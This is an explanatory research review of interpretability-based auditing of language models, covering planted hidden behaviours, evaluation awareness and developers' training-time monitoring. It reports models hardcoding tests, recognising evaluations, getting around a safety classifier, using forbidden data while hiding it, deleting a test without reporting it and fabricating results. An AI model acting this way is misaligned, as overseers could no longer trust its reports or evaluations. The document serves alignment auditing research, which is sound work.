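SAEs helped most clearly with a model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation when it discusses specific legislation. The default agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and the agent with the SAE tool did so in 8. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the tool surfaced themes such as "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks". After seeing these themes, the agent asked the model about AI policy until the model's bias became apparent.

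A difference this large in either direction would arise by chance in about one of 65 comparisons, according to Fisher's exact test. The benchmark has 56 models, so one such result might not mean much by itself. However, chance is a less likely explanation here because the transcripts show the agent following the labels to the right topic.

However, this model was one of the 12 that the researchers used to develop their tools. They tested 11 thresholds for the coherence filter on these models and chose 0.4 because it gave the most useful evidence about the planted behaviours. The gain on this model may therefore be larger than an auditor could expect on a new one.

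Other tools did better on the same model, and an auditor with any of the following would have had little need for the SAE. Auditors succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with scaffolded prefilling and in 15 of 16 with scaffolded text completion, both of which use generated prompts. They succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

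#### The model that hardcodes tests

Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the given test cases, then presents it as a complete solution. The SAE tool returned labels closely related to this behaviour, such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding problems and did not test whether the model hardcoded its solutions.

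The label accurately described a topic, but not what the model does wrong. With the anti-regulation model, the topic was almost enough, because an auditor who asks for opinions on AI laws will see the bias. With the hardcoding model, the agent also had to think to give it a problem with no valid solution and check whether its code merely reproduced the expected outputs. A better label for the same latent probably wouldn't have suggested that test.

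A tool can produce relevant evidence without improving the agent's success rate, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. To study it, they also evaluated the tools without an investigating agent. In one test, a language model received a tool's output and guessed the planted behaviour. In another, a model that knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of output would help an auditor who didn't. The second task is much easier because the model only has to recognise evidence for a behaviour it already knows.

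#### A trigger that the prompts never mention

A third model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped the agent find this. When the agent sampled the user's turn with generated prompts, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different labs. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs when the model had learned the behavior from documents and in 14 of 16 when it had learned it from conversations.

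The SAE tool's fixed prompts don't mention working at Anthropic, so any latent for that trigger may never have activated. Unlike the sampling tool, the SAE tool didn't let the agent try other conversations.

### Testing an SAE trained on generic data

AuditBench used an SAE trained on the original Llama model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the reward-model-bias target and trained a new SAE for it on generic text, leaving out the documents about the Oxford study. They placed the SAE just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias. They also trained a natural language autoencoder at the same layer so they could compare latents with written descriptions.

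A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the target model. One copy, $V$, receives the activations $\mathbf{x}$ for a token and writes a description of them. The other copy, $R$, reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training makes the average reconstruction error small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - R(V(\mathbf{x})) \rVert^2\right]$$

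This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, so that the text starts out readable. The finished descriptions often contain invented details. For example, a description of activations from a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Claims about general themes are more reliable than quotations or names, and so are claims that recur at several tokens. Descriptions also take a lot of compute, at about 500 tokens for each token the auditor examines.

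The agent in this test was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the original auditing game. To win, the agent had to show that the target knew its odd behaviours exploited errors in reward models, not just find the behaviours.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents using these autoencoders succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Agents without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably raise the success rate, whether or not the agents had the training data. Agents using SAEs found latents for individual biases but none for the concept that connected them.

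A written description can combine concepts in a way that no single latent's label does. In successful runs, the agent typically triggered one of the odd behaviours, read descriptions of the response, and found one that described the behaviour as an example of a known reward-model bias.

The comparison gives the natural language autoencoder an advantage, though. Its two halves start as copies of the target, which had already learned about the Oxford study, while the SAE had to learn its dictionary from generic text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that training the new tool drew out knowledge already present in the target. This is useful to an auditor, but it makes the source of a description uncertain, because the copy that writes the description could add information from its own weights that the activations do not contain. An SAE's calculation is simpler and less able to add information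 in this way.

The scoring may also have favoured written descriptions. The researchers added credit for evidence from the model's internals to the rubric from Bricken and colleagues' study. They adjusted the grader until it agreed with their own verdicts on 22 reports, then applied it to all runs. A description that names the concept meets the new criterion directly, while an agent with latents for several biases still has to establish that the target model represents what those biases have in common. The natural language autoencoder helped agents identify the motive but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

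A plain search of the pretraining data worked better than either tool. Agents with access only to that data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. They did better than agents that could also search the data from later training, apparently because those agents expected the cause to be in the later data and looked mainly there.

The two methods can still complement each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that active latents generally supported the descriptions, although the descriptions were often more specific. An auditor could therefore use latents to check a description's general theme, but a latent for Korean history wouldn't confirm that a text mentions a particular king.

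### Predicting how a model will respond to an edit

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to see in a model's activations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody planted. Its automated system, CHIVE, finds unexpected answers to real prompts and changes parts of those prompts to find what causes the behaviour.

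In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave 9 as the highest. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had evidently relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic.

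Each experiment becomes a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by no more than 15. They left out results in between. The false claims were plausible too, because they came from edits the investigating agent had thought worth testing.

Another agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also make five calls to a tool that read the target's activations. With the SAE tool, it could choose up to 32 tokens per call and see labels for the 15 most active latents at each token, so five calls could return up to $5 \times 32 \times 15 = 2{,}400$ labels.

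None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. The table shows the change in AUROC with each tool, measured on 1,294 claims about Gemma. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. A change of zero means the agent did as well with the tool as it did from reading the conversation alone.

| Tool | 2 calls | 5 calls | 10 calls |
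|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | −0.002 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| Natural language autoencoder | −0.008 | −0.012 | −0.006 |
| Sparse autoencoder | +0.003 | −0.005 | −0.001 |

All the 95% confidence intervals include zero. Changing the number of tokens the agent could examine per call with the SAE from 32 to 16 or 64 made no real difference either. The result was the same on a second target, Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

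For the random-number function, the natural language autoencoder's description of a number "between min and max" helped the agent see that the parameter names were responsible. But such successes were offset by cases in which a tool missed the relevant information or misled the agent.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs usually described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Among claims whose edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a causal connection for only 0.6%. A list of latents has the same problem. Labels about minimum values and random numbers would describe the prompt's subject, which the agent can already read, without explaining why the model got the range wrong.

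Interpretability tools may do better with planted behaviours because narrow fine-tuning can make a model represent a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, such as its secret word. An auditor can then look for concepts that seem out of place. In CHIVE, the cause of the behaviour is part of the prompt, so it doesn't look unusual. Hidden motives in a real model could resemble either case. A model that represents its reward while answering an unrelated question might have an out-of-place latent, but a model that has only learned a bad habit might not.

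CHIVE tests only part of what auditors do. The agent already knows which behaviour it is trying to explain, while an auditor often has to discover the behaviour first. The agent also can't use steering, because changing the target's activations would come close to running the experiment whose result it has to predict. So the study doesn't show that latents are useless for finding a hypothesis or for testing one by intervention.

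Karvonen and colleagues question how much help auditors need to form hypotheses. They described four behaviours from the natural language autoencoder paper to two older Claude models, leaving out the causes that researchers had found with the autoencoder. For every behaviour, each model named the correct cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The autoencoder may still have helped the researchers notice the cause, but a language model could have suggested it using far fewer resources. This finding doesn't apply to a planted behaviour that nobody has observed, because the auditor has nothing to describe to the model.

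In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools only as suggestive evidence. They also want investigators to distinguish what the tool revealed from what anyone could learn by reading the transcript. By that standard, when an auditing agent cites a fitting latent in a successful report, researchers still need to know whether the same agent would have succeeded without it.

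### Whether the agents are to blame

These agents may not know how to use latents, and AuditBench gives this explanation some support. Agents never called the basic text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, and having the tool made no difference to their average success. When a second model generated the prompts for them, success rose to 58.0%. The underlying method was the same, so the first result was due more to how the agents used the tool than to the limits of text completion.

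Agents can also waste time on a tool's output. Agents that read the Petri summaries ran roughly one test on the target for every three that the default agent ran. Half of these agents used their tests to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. A long list of labels could distract an agent in the same way, especially when some of the labels are wrong. AuditBench's auditor was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger agents may need less help turning evidence into a hypothesis.

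But poor tool use is a less convincing explanation for the other results. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test, agents built on the same model and scaffold benefited from written descriptions but not from latents. The agents may have found prose easier to use than lists of labels, but that would still be a reason for an auditor to prefer the descriptions.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried to improve how their agents used the tools. They revised the instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. On short transcripts, they gave the agent the natural language autoencoder's description of every token, so that it couldn't fail by choosing the wrong tokens. None of these changes helped. The agents may still have overlooked useful signals, but simple neglect of the tools cannot explain the result.

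The tests don't establish whether agents would do better with a fuller set of methods for searching latents. The AuditBench agent received a fixed list of labels. It couldn't choose the conversations, compare the target's latents with those of the original Llama, read the passages behind a label or steer with a suspicious latent. The CHIVE agent could choose which tokens to examine, but it too saw labels without the passages behind them, and it used existing labels from Neuronpedia.

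To follow up on the hardcoding model, researchers could give an agent the same labels, require it to list several ways a model might misbehave in each topic, and have it test for all of them. To show that the latents were responsible for any improvement, they would also need to run the agent with the same instructions and randomly chosen topics. Otherwise, a higher success rate might only mean that the instructions led the agent to ask better questions.

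## Searching for latents in developers' audits of their own models

Developers can search for latents in ways that outside auditors usually can't, because they have copies of the model saved during training, the transcripts it produced along the way, and the means to train a dictionary for it. But unlike in tests on planted behaviours, nobody knows what there is to find in a new model, so developers can't count what their search missed.

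A developer can start with the latents whose activity changed most during training, or with a list of worrying concepts. Anthropic has tried both.

### Starting from change

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, published at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests based on a model's internals. During training, Sonnet 4.5 wrote more and more often that a scenario looked like a test. Models rarely misbehave in scenarios where they make such remarks, so their good results may not carry over to real use. Excluding the transcripts with these remarks might not have solved this problem, because the model might also recognise tests without mentioning it.

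The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training. The index numbers of its latents run past one million. They then applied this dictionary to an early snapshot and to the final model, and computed how much each latent's average activation had changed:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S}\left(f_i^{\text{final}}(t) - f_i^{\text{early}}(t)\right)$$

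The comparison makes sense only if the dictionary works on both snapshots. Reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable, which shows that the dictionary still described the activations well, but some latents could still have changed meaning.

Four of the eight datasets contained scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. For one of these, the synthetic "honeypots", the researchers measured activations on the prompts alone, so both snapshots processed the same text and the final model's own remarks about tests couldn't have caused the increases. For the other three, they included the model's responses, so the remarks could have contributed. The table shows where some of the latents ranked among the ten largest increases, with a dash for those outside the top ten.

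| Label | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Colons after JSON field names | 6 | – | 4 | 4 |

"Fake or suspicious content" was the only latent that appeared in all four top-ten lists. It fires on false statements and invented terms, and promotes tokens such as "fake" and "fraud".

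Anthropic still needed labels to choose latents from the ranked shortlist, because many of the other top latents concerned formatting, code or fragments of words. The researchers investigated the first four latents in the table, checking their examples and writing their labels by hand. They also labelled the roleplay latent, which ranked first for financial crimes, but didn't pursue it. That latent may reflect make-believe in general, or something unrelated. Labels about fakery stood out partly because the researchers already suspected that the model recognised tests. Someone with a different worry might have started with the latent for refusals and cautious language, which ranked second for the honeypots.

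The other datasets show why a large change isn't suspicious by itself. On random chat questions, the many latents that became much more active mostly represented the format of a conversation. On questions designed to elicit flattery, latents for factual explanation became more active, which fits other evidence that the model had become less sycophantic. Some decreases were informative too. On the honeypots, the latents whose activity fell most included one for mystical and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs.

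A second method gave a similar result without using latents. The researchers exaggerated the difference between two models' scores for each possible next token, which strengthened the newer model's distinctive behaviors. With this change, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more frequently, and often earlier in its response.

None of the notable increases involved deception or secrecy, although Anthropic calls these experiments "far from airtight". Comparing two snapshots can't detect a latent that is equally active in both, so it would miss a deceptive habit the model had already learned by the early snapshot. Averaging over tokens would also dilute the signal from a latent that fires only when the model lies.

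### Steering as confirmation

To find out whether these latents affected behaviour, the researchers subtracted their directions at every token, which should make the model less inclined to treat a scenario as fake. They tested the four latents from the ranking and six more found in other ways, such as by checking which latents were active when the model mentioned a test. They also tested four directions built from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

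| Scenario | Mentioned a test, no steering | Misbehaved, no steering | Misbehaved, with steering | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, every direction made the model mention a test less often. Anthropic also steered with ten random latents at the same strength, which reduced these mentions less and caused no misbehaviour. This control matters because any strong enough steering might disrupt a model's good conduct. One bad action in 100 might be luck, but eight or nine are hard to dismiss when the random latents caused none.

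Suppressing the "Fake or suspicious content" latent had its clearest effect in longer conversations, which an automated auditor ran from 50 sets of instructions. In one, the model had to train a content filter and could improve its score by using real user data marked "Do Not Use". It ordinarily left the data out, but with the latent suppressed it used the data and wrote that this violated the policy. In most of the added misbehaviour, the model similarly went along with harmful instructions or a tempting situation. It did not begin to pursue goals of its own, and it did not behave worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in these audits under any of the steering conditions.

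These results are good evidence that the latents can influence behaviour, but they don't measure how much the latents normally influence it. The researchers chose the steering strength that had the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent. They also subtracted the same amount at every token, including tokens where the latent was inactive, which does more than switch the latent off. The directions might also combine recognising a test with behaving ethically, in which case subtracting them would weaken both. Anthropic can't rule this out but thinks it less likely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the latents' examples mention good or bad conduct.

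### Predicting behaviour without steering

Anthropic next tested whether the latents predicted the unsteered model's behavior. The final model mentioned tests so often that too few responses without such mentions remained for comparison, so the researchers used the early snapshot. They generated ten responses to each of the 100 honeypot prompts and used the four latents' average activations to classify the responses.

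The latents distinguished moderately well between responses that mentioned a test and responses that didn't. However, the averaged activations included those from the responses, so the latents may have been reacting to the mentions. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the latents predicted misbehaviour only weakly, though better than chance. Both predictions were weaker when the researchers used activations from the prompts alone.

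The prompt-only test could never have done very well. All ten responses to a prompt follow the same text, so the prompt activations are identical and can't predict which of the ten will be bad. A latent that is about equally active on every honeypot also can't explain why the model misbehaves more on some honeypots than others, even if it makes the model more careful on all of them. The weak prediction is therefore consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the growth of "Fake or suspicious content" partly explains why the final model misbehaves less in these tests.

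Later evidence weakens that inference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, reports no clear correlation between how far latents' activity shifted during the later stages of training and how strongly steering with them affected behaviour. A latent's effect also often changed during training, so a latent could come to affect behaviour more without becoming more active.

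### Testing effects before reading labels

If the change in a latent's activation is a poor guide to its effect, auditors can measure the effects of many latents directly. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, did this with versions of GPT-4o that had learned to behave maliciously from narrow training on bad advice. It used the same dictionary of about two million latents as the earlier work on the toxic persona latent, which had become more active after such training, but it looked for latents that had become less active.

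The study ranked latents by how their activity changed on a small set of open-ended prompts and kept the 1,000 that had fallen most. It then steered the misaligned models with every one of these, adding the latent's direction at all tokens, and measured whether the models behaved better. Only after this screen did it interpret the latents that had worked. These are the ten that restored good behaviour most strongly:

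| Rank by fall in activity | Label |
|---|---|
| 1 | Explanatory content |
| 66 | Sad news |
| 75 | Quotes in official announcements |
| 135 | Planning advice |
| 249 | Formal documentation |
| 278 | Answer in question-and-answer text |
| 348 | Answer in question-and-answer text |
| 505 | Directive advice |
| 860 | Supportive peer advice |
| 950 | Lifestyle advice |

An auditor who read only the 150 latents with the largest decreases would have seen four of these ten. Filtering by label would have removed more of them, since few auditors would associate "sad news" or "quotes in official announcements" with malice in a model. Steering with the latents before considering their labels kept them in the search.

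Steering with the top latent brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models, whereas steering with any of the other nine made answers less coherent. GPT-5 read the web passages that activate the top latent and described them as "instructional explanatory content", which gives little hint of the latent's importance. In chats, however, the latent fires most strongly on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and no other latent is as active there. It also fires slightly on "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and on "you" in users' messages. OpenAI therefore calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

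Subtracting many of the best restorative latents from the original GPT-4o did little to make it misbehave, while latents for misaligned personas could be used both to cause misbehaviour in the original model and to reduce it in a misaligned one. Testing only whether latents could provoke bad behaviour would therefore have missed those whose loss helps the behaviour persist.

This approach takes far more computation than reading labels. If each latent requires 100 answers of 200 tokens, screening 1,000 latents would take 20 million tokens, and a model would have to grade 100,000 answers. Screening the whole dictionary would take 40 billion tokens and 200 million grades. OpenAI therefore relied on the ranking by change to choose the 1,000, and any important latent ranked lower went untested.

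The auditor also has to know which behaviour to measure. The misaligned GPT-4o models had a known fault and a score that measured it, but an auditor of a new model may have neither. A broad set of behavioural tests could replace the score, but it would multiply the amount of testing and detect only the behaviours it covered.

With 1,000 latents tested, some may seem to work by luck, so the auditor should retest the apparent successes on new prompts. Someone still has to interpret the latents that pass, because knowing that a "sad news" latent improves behaviour doesn't explain why it does.

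### Starting from a list of concepts

During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used latents to decide which transcripts people should read. It drew up a list of concepts in advance, including some related to deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, recognising tests, and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). For each concept, an automated system wrote pairs of texts that differed in that concept and used them to find matching latents. The dictionary came from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The researchers later added latents they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

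They periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each latent's highest activation in each one. For a transcript $T$ and latent $i$, the rule for flagging was

$$\max_{t \in T} f_i(t) \geq q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the 99th percentile of the same maximum over a separate calibration set of transcripts. Each latent has its own threshold, so latents with naturally large activations don't crowd out the others.

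A percentile measures how unusual an activation is, not whether the model did anything wrong. About 1% of harmless transcripts like those in the calibration set will exceed each latent's threshold. If 50 latents fired independently, about 40% of such transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. Longer transcripts also have more chances to produce a high maximum. If a transcript were ten times as long as the calibration ones, and each tenth of it had an independent 1% chance of exceeding a given threshold, the whole transcript would have a nearly 10% chance of exceeding it.

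A problem that is common in the calibration set can also raise the threshold so much that the rule misses most cases of it. Suppose a latent fires strongly in the 5% of calibration transcripts where the model cheats, and only weakly in the rest. The 99th percentile then falls among the cheating transcripts, and the rule flags only the fifth of them where the latent fires most strongly. The calibration set therefore needs to contain few examples of the behaviour, which is hard to guarantee before anyone has looked for it.

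Many flags are irrelevant because, for example, a latent for manipulation also fires when the model reads about manipulation. Anthropic had Claude group the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those where the latent had fired for reasons like this or because the model was writing fiction. It then filtered the rest for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the most concerning clusters. Looking only at tokens on the assistant's turn would have avoided some of the irrelevant flags, but not those caused by the model writing fiction.

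The search found real incidents. In one, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model looked through the file system for information about how its task would be scored, and the model eventually found files that specified the grading criteria. In another, the model couldn't complete a task with its browser tools, so it opened the application finder and ran shell commands from there. Latents for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" fired as it planned and did this.

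The third published case was less obvious from the behaviour alone. The task required the model to delete files, but a bug had left it without the tool to delete them, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, but a latent for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while the model considered it. Anthropic worried that rewarding a model for ignoring a restriction, when it internally represents doing so as morally wrong, could encourage it to ignore other instructions.

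In the first two cases, a reader could have recognised the problem from the model's actions. Here the concern comes from the latent, so it depends on the latent's label being right. If the latent also responds to awkward workarounds in general, the episode is much less worrying. Anthropic published the latent's top examples and the tokens it promotes, but no steering test, so the moral interpretation remains a plausible hypothesis.

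Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that this monitoring revealed, but never rewarded or penalised the model for its latent activations. Doing so could have taught the model to keep misbehaving without activating the latents.

Searching from a list finds only the concepts on it and any closely related latents that the paired texts happen to select. Such a list would probably not have included chocolate in recipes, one of the biases planted in the first auditing game. Looking first at what changed between two snapshots could reveal such a latent, as long as the behaviour appeared in the chosen texts and developed after the earlier snapshot. The list doesn't need an earlier snapshot, so developers can use it to monitor a model throughout training and catch habits that were there from the beginning. Because the two methods miss different things, a developer with the necessary snapshots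 has reason to use both.

### Latents for a bad act and latents for bad intent

After flagging a transcript, an auditor still has to decide what the active latents indicate about the model's reasons. In one case Anthropic describes, a safety classifier blocked an early version of Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous permissions setting to a script. The model agreed with the block, then wrote the script so the user could add the setting at launch. As it wrote the plan, latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, although the text mentioned none of these.

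Although those labels look like evidence of bad faith, Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the model getting around a check, without indicating that it thought this was wrong. The researchers also used an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in words in the same way as the natural language autoencoders in the previous section. Its descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. The verbalizer can invent details, so its evidence in the model's favour isn't conclusive either.

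In another case, the model was told not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad, and the forbidden answer appeared in the results. No concerning latents were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that this was an accident. The context makes an accident plausible, but the latents' inactivity adds little evidence, since latents often fail to fire on suitable text. The model then used the answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Latents for cheating and manipulation fired as it did so, though the model also explained its reasoning openly.

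Steering can be hard to interpret for a related reason. In one transcript, the model searched the computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Subtracting a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made the model do this less often and use ordinary methods instead. Adding the latent also made it search less often, because it recognised the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made bad behaviour more common and a larger one suppressed it. Anthropic suggests that such latents represent both an action and its bad connotations. An auditor who tests a latent at only one strength could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about what it does, and OpenAI's screen, which used one fixed strength, could have missed such latents.

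Some of the causes were also concepts that nobody would list as dangers. The researchers steered the model with a large panel of latents and other directions to study destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked it to delete. Directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more common, while directions for frustration and paranoia made them rarer. The calm directions seem to have increased destructive actions by making the model stop to think less often before acting.

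Anthropic had trouble tracing changes in behaviour to particular latents. It learned more about some of these changes from a text search for key phrases and commands, which was enough to trace them to training examples that directly rewarded similar actions.

### A known miss and the move to written descriptions

In one transcript, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention the deletion in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens and included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". A latent for self-aware rule-breaking fired at the deletion, but Anthropic found no latent for awareness of a grader.

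The prompt had mentioned a reward for passing the tests, which could account for some of the descriptions. The researchers still trusted the descriptions because they recurred at so many tokens, and suspected that the dictionary was too small to have learned the concept. The layer is another possible explanation, because it was past the model's midpoint, and researchers had found no latent for reward-model bias past the midpoint of the earlier target.

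The miss came to light only because a second tool had examined the same transcript. In principle, auditors could use the overlap between two tools to estimate how much both had missed. Suppose latents revealed 40 problems in a set of transcripts, written descriptions revealed 50, and 20 were in both groups. If the tools were independent, the estimated total would be

$$\frac{40 \times 50}{20} = 100$$

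The tools found 70 different problems between them, so about 30 would remain. But two tools that read the same model's activations will tend to find the same obvious cases, so the true number remaining would probably be higher. Neither tool would find a motive that left no readable trace at the chosen layer.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports the same kind of monitoring used for Mythos Preview, but the method changed over the summer of 2026. For the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, a Claude-based investigator read transcripts with the help of a natural language autoencoder and looked for places where the autoencoder's descriptions differed from what the model had written. Claude then clustered the findings and people reviewed them, following the method in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July. The September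 card reports no search through latents in its analysis of the model's internals.

Latents also helped select the transcripts in the Mythos Preview audit, whereas in the Mythos 5.1 audit the investigator examined transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. One reason may be that producing SAE activations for whole transcripts takes much less compute than producing written descriptions. But an auditor who examines only flagged behaviour will miss cases like the emptied files, where the behaviour looks acceptable and only the internal evidence is worrying.

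The descriptions could convey details that are hard to fit in a latent's label. In one coding session, Mythos 5.1 reported that its second strategy for a browser game "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The descriptions at those tokens indicated that the model "never actually ran it in the session" and was making up the experiment. The transcript was enough to show that the claim was false, but the descriptions added evidence that the model represented it as false, which would make it a fabrication rather than a mistake. Anthropic did not consider this or the other patterns it found to be signs of significant misalignment.

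Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Their audit again used an investigator with interpretability tools, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The passages quoted there don't identify the tools, which may or may not include latents. A judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for several internal states, and a score of 6 or more meant the evidence connected the state to a specific choice by the audited model. For recognising a test, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

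These percentages let readers compare models, but they depend on the judgement of both the investigator and the judge, and nobody has a correct list to check them against. They also don't show how the model would have acted if it had believed the situation was real. The main objection from cheema is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much that belief would change the model's behaviour. The Sonnet 4.5 audit had at least tried to measure this by suppressing the latents for fake and fictional content and counting how often the model misbehaved.
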